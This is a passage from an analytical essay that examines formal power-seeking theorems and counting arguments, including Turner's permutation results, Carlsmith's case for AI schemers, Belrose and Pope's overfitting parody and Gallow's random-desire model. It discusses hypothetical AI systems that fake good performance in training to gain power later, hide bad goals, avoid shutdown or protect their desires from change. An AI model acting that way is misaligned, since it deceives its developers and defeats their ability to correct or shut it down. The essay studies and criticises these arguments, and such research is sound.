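Turner and Tadepalli assume closure explicitly, in the second condition of their theorem. Neutral procedures satisfy the first and third conditions when B contains enough copies of A, but the theorem needs only retargetability, which is weaker than neutrality.

Closure, like neutrality, has to hold in only one direction, because the proof turns goals that favour death into goals that favour survival and never the reverse. If designers could reliably exclude versions a and b, the two in which death is best, the remaining four would not be closed under permutation, since swapping death and the cherry in version c gives the excluded version a. But all four favour survival, so the conclusion would be stronger. If instead only a, b and c were plausible, two out of three would favour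 death and the theorem would not apply. Whether closure fails in a way that matters depends on which objectives people can realistically specify.

Weighting the members of an orbit evenly is not part of either theorem. Turner and colleagues point out in a footnote that "most" implicitly counts each member equally, however likely people are to specify it. They think that without further information one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking in the situations they cover. But designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than choosing one arbitrarily. Turner and colleagues reply only that the versions that avoid harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify.

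The count in the table would remain four to two even if training almost always produced version a. Inferring "probably" from "most goals" therefore requires an assumption about how likely the different versions are, such as that they are equally likely. Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

### How much bias the theorem tolerates

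A simple procedure illustrates how far an agent can depart from neutrality before the tendency disappears, though it doesn't model any real training method. With probability q, Pac-Man goes left and dies, whatever his utility function. Otherwise he chooses the outcome with the highest utility. One could think of q as the proportion of training runs in which he never discovers the corridor.

In versions a and b, death is the best outcome, so he dies for certain. In the other four versions, he dies with probability q and reaches the best fruit with probability 1 − q. These four versions favour survival when q is below 1/2 and tie when q is 1/2. Above 1/2, all six versions favour death. When q is 1, he is the "stubborn" agent that Turner and Tadepalli give as an example of a procedure that is not retargetable.

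Any q above zero violates even the one-sided form of neutrality. In version a, death has probability 1. Swapping the values of death and the cherry should therefore give the cherry probability 1, but it gives only 1 − q. The procedure is still two-fold retargetable for every q below 1/2, because each swap changes which set is more likely. The main theorem therefore applies to some procedures that are considerably biased against survival.

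The next table compares the number of versions that favour survival with the overall probability of survival, which is 2/3 × (1 − q) if all six versions are equally likely.

| q | Versions that favour survival | Overall probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 4 of 6 | 53% |
| 0.4 | 4 of 6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0 of 6 | 27% |
| 1 | 0 of 6 | 0% |

When q is between 1/4 and 1/2, most versions favour survival but Pac-Man will probably die, even though all versions are equally likely. He is certain to die in two versions and only somewhat more likely to survive than to die in the other four. So for a biased procedure, an outcome can be improbable even if most of the equally likely versions favour it, because the strength of the preference within each version also matters.

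Adding more fruits closes this gap but does not raise the limit on q. With 1,000 fruits and no bias, 1,000 of every 1,001 versions would favour survival. With q = 0.4, the same versions would still favour it, and the overall probability of survival would be almost 60%. But with q = 0.6, every version would favour death, just as in the maze with two fruits, because the bias would override the agent's goal more than half the time.

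A bias that adds points to one outcome has a different effect. Suppose again that there are 1,000 fruits. The 1,001 outcomes have values evenly spaced from 0 to 10, and the agent adds 3 points to the value of death before choosing the best outcome. The agent then chooses death whenever death's original value is above 7, in about 30% of the versions, compared with 0.1% without the bonus. Survival is still more common than death, but by a factor of a little over 2 instead of 1,000. Adding more fruits within the same range of values would not increase this factor much, because the agent would still choose death whenever its original value was in the top 30% of the range.

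## Which objectives people can specify

People specify goals by rewarding features they can observe, not by choosing a separate number for every state of the world. Pac-Man gains points for eating dots, a football program for scoring touchdowns, and a robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube. Shuffling Pac-Man's rewards among all the game's possible screens would still give a valid reward function, but nobody would write it down. One screen would earn a high reward and a nearly identical one would earn nothing, with no rule to explain the difference.

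A rough count shows how few versions of a reward function people could write down. Suppose a game has 1,000 possible final screens, and the reward is 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest. The orbit of this reward function has about 10^299 members. At 8 bits per character, there are fewer than 10^241 texts of up to 100 characters, so texts that short can specify fewer than one member in 10^58.

Alexander Turner concedes that closure under permutation is unrealistic for this reason. In a toy maze anyone can choose every number freely, but in an environment with a trillion states doing so is practically impossible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a later formal paper, keeps a similar symmetry assumption, that the probability distribution over utility functions stays the same when the outcomes are permuted.

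### Permuting weights instead of states

Turner's repair keeps the counting argument but applies it to something people do choose. Let the reward of a state be a weighted sum of its features:

R(s) = α₁ × feature₁(s) + α₂ × feature₂(s) + …

The designer chooses the weights α. Permuting them gives another objective of the same simple form, which a designer might also have written.

One of Turner's small gridworlds shows the effect. The agent starts between two regions and can't leave a region once it enters. The left region has a blank square and a square with a triangle, and the right has a blank square, a circle and a star. The agent can stay on any of these squares and maximises its average reward, so only the square where it ends up matters. If every square can have its own reward, the right offers three outcomes and the left two. Only one whole copy of the left-hand pair fits among the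 three, so the theorem guarantees that at least half of the versions favour going right or produce a tie. When there are no ties, the exact share that favour going right is three fifths.

Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape. The triangle has the feature list (1, 0, 0), the circle (0, 1, 0), the star (0, 0, 1), and both blank squares (0, 0, 0). Swapping the triangle's weight with the circle's, or with the star's, turns the left-hand lists into lists available on the right. The right contains two copies of the left, so the guarantee rises to two thirds. The blank squares, which made the two sides look more equal, no longer affect the count. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1, for example, the agent goes left only when the triangle has the 3, which happens in two of the six arrangements.

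Turner gives a general condition under which a symmetry between states carries over to features. Swapping states and then listing their features must give the same result as listing the features and then swapping them. If φ swaps the states and ψ swaps the features, this means

feat(φ(s)) = ψ(feat(s))

for every state s. In the gridworld, let φ swap the triangle square with the circle square and the two blank squares with each other. Starting from the triangle square, φ gives the circle square, which has the list (0, 1, 0). Alternatively, the triangle's list is (1, 0, 0), and swapping its first two entries also gives (0, 1, 0). Mathematicians say that the two operations commute.

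The choice of features can also weaken the tendency. Suppose an agent has one way to be dead and 1,000 ways to be alive, but the reward has only two features, "dead" and "alive". If every outcome could have its own reward, objectives that favour survival would outnumber those that favour death by 1,000 to 1. With only two weights, the ratio falls to 1 to 1, because swapping the weights turns any objective that favours survival into one that favours death. The commuting condition fails here, since swapping death with one of the living states leaves the other 999 alive, but swapping the two features relabels them all as dead. The 1-to-1 guarantee still holds, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Thorstad makes a similar objection to the original count. Adding many near-identical shutdown states would make most permuted goals favour shutdown, but an agent that values similar states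 alike would treat them much like a single state.

With other features, the theorem may not apply. One example is a reward that is a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates, α₁x + α₂y. In one of Turner's grids, the agent starts at (0, 0). Going up leads only to (0, 1), while the squares it can reach by going right include (1, 0). If going up is strictly best, swapping the two weights makes going right strictly best, so at least half the arrangements of the weights favour going right or produce a tie. In another grid, going left leads to (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). Swapping the coordinates of the left-hand squares gives (0, −1) and (−1, −1), neither of which is on the right, so the theorem doesn't apply to this grid.

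If both weights are −1 in this second grid, the left-hand squares are worth 1 and 2 and the right-hand squares are worth −1 and −2, so the agent goes left. Swapping the weights changes nothing because they are equal. Weights of −1 and −3 also send the agent left in either order, while any two positive weights send it right. Changing the signs of both weights would reverse the agent's choice, but permuting the weights can't change their signs. The agent's direction therefore depends on whether the designer rewards or penalises large coordinates, and we can't learn that from the counting argument.

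### Games with weighted rewards

Turner and Tadepalli prove a result of this kind for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The reward is a weighted sum of the items the player holds after 1,000 steps. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or nothing, while one who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch, only an amulet, or nothing. Swapping the key's weight with each of the other three gives three copies of the outcomes available by staying, so a reward maximiser favours leaving by at least 3 to 1. If every screen could have its own reward, the factor would be far larger, roughly the number of final screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't. The item-based reward, which a person could plausibly write, therefore gives a weaker but still substantial guarantee.

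They also point out an exception when all four weights are zero, since every permutation leaves them unchanged. A learner with no reward signal tends to stay in the first room because of its inductive bias, and permuting the zeros cannot make it go elsewhere.

Turner reasons similarly about StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight. The reward is a weighted sum of the resources the agent holds at the end. Turner varies only the weights in this sum and keeps the opponent's policy, the network architecture and the training method fixed.

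- **All weights zero.** Every game earns the same reward, so gradient descent changes nothing. The randomly initialised network soon loses to any reasonable opponent and doesn't seek power.
- **All weights negative.** The network quickly learns to throw away its resources and collect no more. After that, winning or losing makes no difference to its reward, so it has no real reason to seek power.
- **At least one weight positive.** The network learns to gather as much of that resource as it can, which in this game involves seeking power.

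Permuting the weights can't move an objective from one of these groups to another, because it doesn't change how many weights are positive. Turner argues that in the third group, no arrangement leads to a policy that simply dies. Closure is then trivially true, because no objectives favour death and so there are no permuted versions to check. The conclusion depends much more on how resources work in StarCraft, and on whether designers reward or penalise them, than on the number of outcomes.

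One reader objected that negative weights don't always remove the incentive to seek power. If the agent started with a huge stockpile and the opponent could interfere with its efforts to get rid of it, the agent might need to cripple the opponent first. Similarly, in a chess variant where each player tries to be checkmated, the winner has to build a dominant position before forcing the opponent to deliver mate. Turner agreed that some games would work this way, but said that StarCraft as people play it would not, because players start with few resources.

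In his Minecraft example, Turner also considers the difficulty of learning. The reward depends on the weights given to the amounts of iron ore and coal in chests within 100 blocks of the starting point after two in-game days. With zero weights, nothing steers the agent towards the few sequences of actions that would gain it power. With negative weights, it learns not to store these resources in chests, but gets almost no other learning signal. If a weight is positive, Turner expects the agent to stay alive, provided the learning process is good enough. These are predictions, not experimental results, and he admits that one could have made them without the theorems.

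### Actions, observations and states

What a utility function is allowed to depend on can matter even more than the choice of features. In Turner's example, an agent flips one pixel of a four-pixel black-and-white picture at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on the first step, it "dies", and its later actions no longer affect what it observes. If it starts with the second pixel instead, it keeps control of the picture throughout.

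The table compares these two opening moves for three kinds of utility function. The first kind can depend on everything the agent does and observes, and the second can depend only on what it observes. The third averages the rewards for individual states, so over a long future it depends only on the state where the agent ends up.

| Utility depends on | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Factor in favour of survival |
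|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | about 3 × 10^29 | about 3 × 10^29 | 1 (an even split) |
| Observations only | 1 | about 3 × 10^29 | about 3 × 10^29 |
| Final state | 1 | 16 | 16 |

A dead agent can still choose which pixel to "flip" at each of the remaining 49 steps, but its choices have no effect. If the utility function can depend on these choices, dying leaves 4^49 histories open, as many as surviving. A permutation can swap the two sets of histories, so every orbit splits evenly. If only observations count, all the histories that follow death become a single outcome, and survival is overwhelmingly favored. If only the final state counts, the survival histories merge as well. Four pixels can form only 16 pictures, so the tendency to favor survival is much weaker but still clear.

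Restricting the set of objectives therefore first creates the tendency and then weakens it. The even split in the first row relies on permutations that swap histories after death with histories after survival. Such a permutation usually turns a utility function that ignores actions into one that depends on the futile actions. The new function lies outside the restricted set, so the set is not closed under the swaps that kept the two sides balanced.

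Allowing an agent's utility function to depend on its actions wouldn't necessarily prevent power-seeking. A reader who raised this possibility noted that many functions of actions and observations ignore the actions. Those functions still favour survival as strongly as in the second row. The even split holds only across whole orbits, and most members of an orbit have arbitrary preferences about sequences of movements. Turner says optimal behaviour for such utility functions looks like "random twitching". People rarely want an agent to make a particular sequence of arbitrary movements, so this case has little practical importance, but it shows that complete freedom in choosing goals doesn't by itself favour power.

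The boundary between the first two rows also depends on what counts as an observation. If the screen displayed the agent's previous action, a utility function over observations could depend on actions too, and the tendency would disappear.

Chess programs show a related effect, called the Beal effect. Among programs that look ahead and score the positions they reach with random numbers, those that search deeper consistently beat shallower ones. A move that leads to many further positions has more chances of reaching one with an extreme score, so the program tends to keep its pieces mobile, which is also useful in ordinary chess. A program that looks only one move ahead scores each move directly and has no such tendency.

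### An arbitrary set of plausible objectives

The theorem about retargetable procedures allows any set D of plausible objectives, as long as D contains the n permuted versions of each member that favours the smaller set of outcomes. The factor of n applies only to the members of each orbit that are in D, because Turner and Tadepalli don't count the others.

Suppose the designer of the gridworld with shapes would reward exactly one shape. Rewarding the triangle sends the agent left, and rewarding the circle or the star sends it right, so the ratio of objectives that favor going right to those that favor going left is 2 to 1. If no designer would reward circles, the ratio falls to 1 to 1. If only triangles are a plausible target, the agent always goes left and the theorem doesn't apply.

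Structure in people's objectives can therefore strengthen, weaken or remove the tendency towards power, and we have to examine the particular objectives to find out which. Turner is more optimistic about the theorem's reach because he thinks people's methods of specifying objectives are expressive enough for closure to hold in the appropriate situations. That seems plausible for a training method that developers can use for many different tasks, but he does not prove it.

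In 2023 Turner added a warning to his work on utility functions over histories, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it treated reward functions as if they were the goals of trained agents. Choosing D by listing the rewards that people might write has the same problem, because a forecast about trained agents must be based on the goals that training could produce.

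## From "most goals" to "probably"

Even if training could produce every permuted version of a goal, it might produce some far more often than others. In the Pac-Man orbit, two versions favour death and four favour survival. A maximising Pac-Man will therefore probably survive only if the average death-favouring version is less than twice as likely as the average survival-favouring one. With 1,000 fruits, the limit rises to 1,000 times. If all versions are equally likely, the ratio is one, which is below both limits, but that assumption needs to be justified.

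### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad argues that the theorems provide no such reason. In Thorstad's example, an agent can shut itself down, enter a room on the left, or enter one on the right. It values shutdown at 3, two places in the left room at 2 each, two places in the right room at 1 each, and the other three states at 0, so it shuts itself down. If shutdown swapped values with a place in either room, the agent would enter that room instead. Shutdown has the top value in only one in eight permutations. But the agent acts on the values it has, so we can't predict what it will do from facts about their permutations.

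Thorstad suggests the most natural defence is that the agent is lucky to want shutdown. If its designers had built it slightly differently or trained it in a slightly different environment, it could easily have had one of the other versions. A developer who trains many such agents should then expect most to avoid shutdown. But the theorems can't support this defence, because they don't model how an agent acquires its values.

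Thorstad compares the agent with himself. Given a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. He doubts he could easily have had these values the other way round, even with different parents and a different upbringing. If he could also blackmail or murder her, at −150 and −500, the share of permutations of his values that rank a crime highest would rise from one half to three quarters, but he would be no more likely to commit a crime.

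The comparison is a good objection to reasoning from numbers alone. It is a weaker guide to what an AI will value, because Thorstad's confidence in his own values draws on what we know about how people grow up. He argues that a superintelligent agent would need much less than perfect moral learning to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. He offers an exchange with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, as evidence that AI systems can understand morality. He told it to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an agent can know what is right without being motivated to do it, and Thorstad notes that a system with bad goals might have reason to hide them.

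### Dreamland

Thorstad's objection about near-identical shutdown states comes from a case he calls the Dreamland Problem. In it, designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any Dreamland state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorems imply that most permuted goals favour going there. Similarly, if Pac-Man could choose among 98 dream states on the left and two fruits on the right, 98% of the versions of a goal with no ties would send him left.

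A defender of the theorems could accept this result. But then the danger would be easy to remedy, since designers could give every agent a Dreamland and expect most of them to go there and stay. The defender could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would value such similar states about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but it undermines the original count. If a thousand dream states matter little more than one, it also matters little that shutdown is only one state.

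Turner's method of permuting feature weights partly solves this problem. If all the dream states have the same features, adding more of them doesn't change the count. But the result depends on which features we use. With only "dead" and "alive", the count is even, but with a separate feature for each fruit, it favours survival. So we have to decide which differences between outcomes should count before we can infer anything about probability from the count.

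### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference is the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to think one more likely than another. It works well for dice, but the result can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Bertrand's paradox is an example. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then draw a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle). How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

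- **Random endpoints.** Pick two points on the circle and turn the triangle so that one corner lies on the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point lies on the arc between the other two corners. This arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
- **Random distance.** Pick a radius, then a point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
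- **Random midpoint.** Pick a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within a smaller circle of half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

All three calculations are correct. They give different answers because "at random" doesn't specify a method of drawing the chord, and each method spreads the probability evenly over something different.

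The four-pixel example raises the same difficulty for goals. The agent and its opening moves were the same in all three cases, but the count ranged from an even split to about 3 × 10^29 to 1 in favour of survival, depending on what the utility function could take into account. Giving every goal "equal probability" can therefore mean three different things, and each leads to a different forecast.

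In a 2026 forum discussion, one participant used Bertrand's paradox to argue that counts of AI goals depend on the choice of what to count. Another replied that this choice hardly matters for some conclusions, because goals that are good for humans would make up a tiny part of almost any space of goals unless someone deliberately built information about humans into it. The first participant answered with an example of how a selection process can easily find something that is rare among the possibilities. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction might produce one with legs, yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs.

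The two disagreed less than this exchange suggests. The defender of counting treated the count only as a starting point. Using numbers invented for illustration, the defender began with an astronomically small chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly, then raised it to about 20% for one built on a pretrained model and perhaps 50% after further training. The final estimate therefore depends almost entirely on what we know about training. The critic agreed that counts provide some evidence, but thought they provide less the further they are from how developers train systems.

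### The counting argument for scheming

A similar argument concerns AI systems that deceive their developers. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith sets it out in *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023). A schemer, in his sense, is a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. It has to understand that it is in training, and it has to care about what happens after the current "episode", the period over which training pushes it to get good results. The argument has four steps:

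1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can get high reward with any of a very wide range of long-term goals.
3. So there are "more" schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. An honest model must want the coins, the reward itself, or something very closely correlated with them. A schemer could instead want to maximize paperclips, staples, or happiness over all of time. It would collect the coins because good performance might protect its goal from further changes and help it pursue that goal later. The second step therefore relies on instrumental convergence. If power is useful for almost any long-term goal, almost any such goal could be training-compatible.

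Carlsmith isn't sure that scheming would work this well. He imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for a charity, while a machine constantly adjusts his brain to make him stack them better. He might end up caring about bricks, or at least about a different charity. In the same way, training could keep changing a schemer's goal while the schemer played along. If playing along doesn't protect the goal, fewer goals give a model a reason to scheme, which weakens the second step.

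Carlsmith doesn't fully accept the move from the third step to the fourth, which again relies on even weighting. He compares it with guessing where Bob went for dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob may simply prefer Mexican food. If we don't know his taste, we may want to divide our probability more evenly among the cuisines than among the individual restaurants. Carlsmith therefore gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think training avoids them.

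### The same argument applied to overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answers Carlsmith with a parody. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. A network must compute a fairly specific function to generalise, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on examples it hasn't seen. So there are "more" networks that overfit, and by Carlsmith's reasoning we should expect training to produce one. In practice, trained networks usually generalise.

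Belrose and Pope's numerical example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. The numbers run from 0 to 9,999, so there are 100 million ordered pairs and 19,999 possible sums. About 10^430,100,828 functions assign one of these sums to every pair. The network is trained on only 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 of the functions fit that training data perfectly. If we picked one of these at random, it would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any particular new problem right, and we would expect about 5,000 correct answers out of almost 100 million. The fraction of these functions that get more than half of the new problems right was too small for their software to calculate. Yet networks trained on this task generalise to new problems.

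Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. The experimenters trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks got nearly all of the training examples right but scored little better than chance, which was 50%, on new ones. Ordinary training in the same setting produced a network that scored 98.5% on new examples, even though there were many bad solutions close by.

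This is also a serious problem for inferring probabilities from the power-seeking theorems. In the addition example, training reliably finds functions that are outnumbered by vastly more than 3 × 10^29 to 1. A strong bias in training could therefore easily outweigh a majority of goals of 1,000 to 1, or even 3 × 10^29 to 1, which would look decisive under even weighting. The bias could equally favour the majority, so this doesn't show that trained agents will avoid power.

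A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out a counterpart to the parody that involves goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem. An enormous number of strange goals would still have fitted all the episodes, but the agent learned the intended one.

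Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody can't support such a low figure by itself. It removes one reason to expect schemers, but a confident prediction that they won't appear needs evidence that training works against them. Belrose and Pope sketch some such evidence but leave most of it for later work.

### Turner's change of view

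Turner came to agree that such counts, including his own, are poor evidence. In March 2024 he called himself something of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments, citing his two papers with the main power-seeking theorems. He blamed the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward, and said he had spent thousands of hours on the theorems because of it. The proofs are still valid, but he no longer thinks they are much evidence of what training will produce.

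Turner's conclusion applies only to models that developers first train to predict text and then adjust lightly using human feedback. He thinks the counting arguments give practically no evidence that such models will become schemers as they get larger. He explicitly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents, and he still worries that people will turn models into agents and give them large projects.

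The exclusion matters because developers now train many systems to carry out long tasks by themselves. Carlsmith thinks that goals extending beyond the episode are more likely in models trained for long-term aims, such as making money for a company over the next year. Turner's argument does not address this concern, although it would still be a mistake to treat a count as a probability, the error he identified, when reasoning about those systems.

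### Does the overfitting evidence apply to schemers?

Carlsmith replied to the parody by extending the restaurant example. Suppose Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know nothing about his taste. A Chinese restaurant seems a good guess for where he'll have dinner. We then learn that last week he went golfing, although the town had 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. The same reasoning would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't think this should change our guess about dinner very much, since a method for guessing under ignorance will sometimes fail.

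It would be different if we had seen Bob seek out Mexican food in another town full of Chinese restaurants. Carlsmith thinks critics need this more specific kind of evidence. They have to identify a property that training favours and show that honest models have it and schemers don't. "Behaving the same way on new examples" isn't such a property, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. Simplicity is a more promising candidate, but whether a preference for simple functions would count against schemers is disputed.

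Carlsmith is right that good performance on new examples doesn't rule out scheming, because a test set usually resembles the training data and a schemer would try to do well on both. But in his reply he defends only the weak conclusion that scheming deserves attention. Belrose and Pope object that even the hazy argument spreads probability over an ill-defined set of "ways" to become a schemer, and that researchers once found a hazy argument for overfitting just as appealing. Facts about golf are also little evidence about food, whereas overfitting and scheming both result from the same training procedure. How much evidence overfitting should give us about scheming depends on what makes networks generalise.

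### Counting parameter settings instead of functions

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that the parody counts the wrong things. Many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function, and he argues that a valid count must include all of them. A simple function needs only some of the available weights or program instructions, so the rest can vary without changing the function.

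A toy example shows how this can reverse a count. Suppose a program consists of 20 binary digits. A program that computes a straight line through the training data uses five of them and ignores the other fifteen, so there are 2^15 = 32,768 versions of it. A program that memorises the training data uses twelve digits to store the answers and the other eight to determine its answers elsewhere, so there are 2^8 = 256 such programs, each computing a different function. The memorising functions outnumber the line by 256 to 1, but the programs that compute the line outnumber those that memorise by 128 to 1. On Hubinger's view, a proper counting argument therefore correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

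It could still predict schemers, as Steven Byrnes argued in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. A program needs extra digits to specify helpfulness as its goal, so one that takes its goal from whatever arbitrary digits come next can be shorter and has many more versions. If the system is capable enough to scheme, nearly all these versions will behave well in training, whatever goal the digits encode. Byrnes acknowledges that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts against schemers if training favours fast programs.

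Byrnes's argument assumes that a model has something like a slot for its goal, separate from the machinery that pursues it. Belrose and Pope doubt this. They think networks learn many habits that particular situations trigger, and that a "goal" is often just our summary of the resulting behaviour. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed restricting the principle of indifference to whatever is most basic in explaining the rest. Under that restriction, we might be able to spread our probability evenly over goals if goals explain behaviour, but not if the habits are more basic. Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's principle anyway, but they think it is the most plausible way to defend counting goals without also having to predict overfitting.

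Turner agrees that counting parameter settings is much better than counting functions, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to do it for scheming. Belrose pointed out that "more settings produce schemers than honest models" is an empirical claim that may be false. Hubinger accepts that a realistic count is hard to connect to something as abstract as deception. His correction answers the parody, but nobody in the exchange produced a count that favours schemers in real networks.

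### What follows if desires really are random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, takes a different approach. He grants that an AI's desires are random, specifies exactly what this means, and asks how much power-seeking follows. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world might turn out. His probability distribution over these numbers meets three conditions:

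- No outcome has a higher expected value than any other.
- Each outcome's value is as likely to be a given amount above this average as the same amount below it.
- Learning the value of some outcomes tells us nothing about the value of the others.

Outcomes include what Sia does, so she may care about her actions as well as their results. Under these conditions, for any two actions in a one-off decision, she is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. But with three or more actions, some may be more likely than others to be the one she ranks highest. Gallow finds three such tendencies.

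Sia tends to choose actions that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average of several values, so it is rarely very high or very low, whereas an action with a certain result is more often the best or the worst option. The effect can be small. If one action has a certain result, two others are fifty-fifty gambles over separate outcomes, and all the values come from the same normal distribution, the certain action is best about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32%. This tendency doesn't clearly favour power. Gallow points out that if Sia improved her own mind, she might leave more to chance, because she wouldn't know what she would choose afterwards.

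Sia also tends to choose actions that give her more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, she is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes and their values are independent draws from the same distribution, the first is the best one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten. This resembles the result for Pac-Man, who prefers the corridor two times in three. But Sia's result depends on Gallow's third condition. If the nine later prizes were practically identical and Sia valued them alike, the probability of waiting would fall to about one half, for the same reason that a sophisticated agent might be unimpressed by the size of Dreamland.

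Finally, Sia often tends to protect her present desires. Suppose that she can keep them and later choose between prizes a and b, or let them change in a way that guarantees she will choose a. She may also care about the change itself, so there are three possible outcomes: a with her present desires, b with her present desires, and a with changed desires. Keeping her desires gives her access to the first two. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two times in three. Gallow regards protecting one's desires as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of convergent means.

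Gallow doesn't find a general tendency towards survival, resources or technology. An option that leaves Sia more choices later can also make her more likely to die. In another of his examples, she can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so if her desires are random, she can be much more likely to play than to take the safe option. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still unlikely to say either.

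One critic objected that comparing two complete plans misses the point of instrumental convergence. Sia might be equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, yet nearly all the plans that could turn out best might begin with improving her technology. Gallow's result about later choices partly answers this, since it concerns a first step that many plans share. The Russian roulette example shows that the shared step can be dangerous, so whether it amounts to seeking power depends on the particular decision.

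In reply to criticism of an earlier draft, Gallow said that anyone who rejects his distribution should say which one to use instead. For a trained AI, the obvious basis for an alternative is the training process. Gallow mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. To replace his distribution with a realistic one, researchers would have to find out which solutions training tends to produce, and how strong that tendency is.

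## Simplicity bias in neural networks

Computer scientists formalized the need for an inductive bias in the no-free-lunch theorems. In experiments on small networks, random weights produced functions with short descriptions far more often than if all functions were equally likely, and trained networks showed largely the same bias.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Suppose three closed boxes contain the values 10, 5 and 0, with all six arrangements equally likely, and someone wants to find the 10 in as few openings as possible. Whichever box they open first has a one in three chance of holding it. If it doesn't, the other two boxes are equally likely to hold it. Every search order therefore takes two openings on average. The same argument applies to any set of arrangements that is closed under permutation, provided they are all equally likely.

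The six arrangements form an orbit, like the six versions of Pac-Man's utility function. The argument also uses the same two premises, closure and even weighting. In the search problem, these premises imply that all strategies are equally good. In the power-seeking argument, they imply that the larger set of outcomes is more likely to contain the best one. As with Pac-Man, the conclusion depends on the weights. If people usually put the 10 in the left-hand box, a searcher who opens that box first will need fewer than two openings on average.

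Suppose a learner has seen the labels, each 0 or 1, of three out of four inputs and must predict the fourth. There are 16 possible target functions, and exactly two agree with the three known labels. One labels the fourth input 0 and the other labels it 1, so any prediction is right for one target and wrong for the other. Averaged over all 16 targets, every learner is right half the time. For this result to hold, permuting the inputs must leave the set of targets unchanged, and so must flipping the label of any single input. Permutation alone isn't enough because, for example, it preserves the set of targets that label exactly one input 1, and if the learner has already seen that input, the last label must be 0.

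Sterkenburg (2026) concludes in *Solomonoff induction* that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. Neural networks often predict well on new examples, so the tasks people give them can't be a fair sample of all possible functions, and the networks' bias must suit those tasks.

### From weights to functions

The parameter-function map matches each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. As with the 20-digit programs, some functions have far more settings than others, so weights drawn at random are more likely to produce those functions.

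For a single artificial neuron with two inputs, the parameter settings that produce each function can be counted by hand. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the neuron outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose that w₁ and w₂ can each be −1, 0 or 1, that b can be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, and that all 36 settings are equally likely. A function is a list of four outputs, one for each of the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and there are 16 such lists.

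| Function | Answers | Settings out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0000 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 1111 | 12 |
| Twelve others, including AND (0001) and "copy x₁" (0011) | various | 1 each |
| XOR ("the inputs differ") and its opposite | 0110, 1001 | 0 |

If all 16 functions were equally likely, the two constant functions would have a combined probability of 1/8. With random weights, their combined probability is 2/3, because b often outweighs the other two terms. For example, when b is 1.5, the output is 1 for every input unless both weights are −1.

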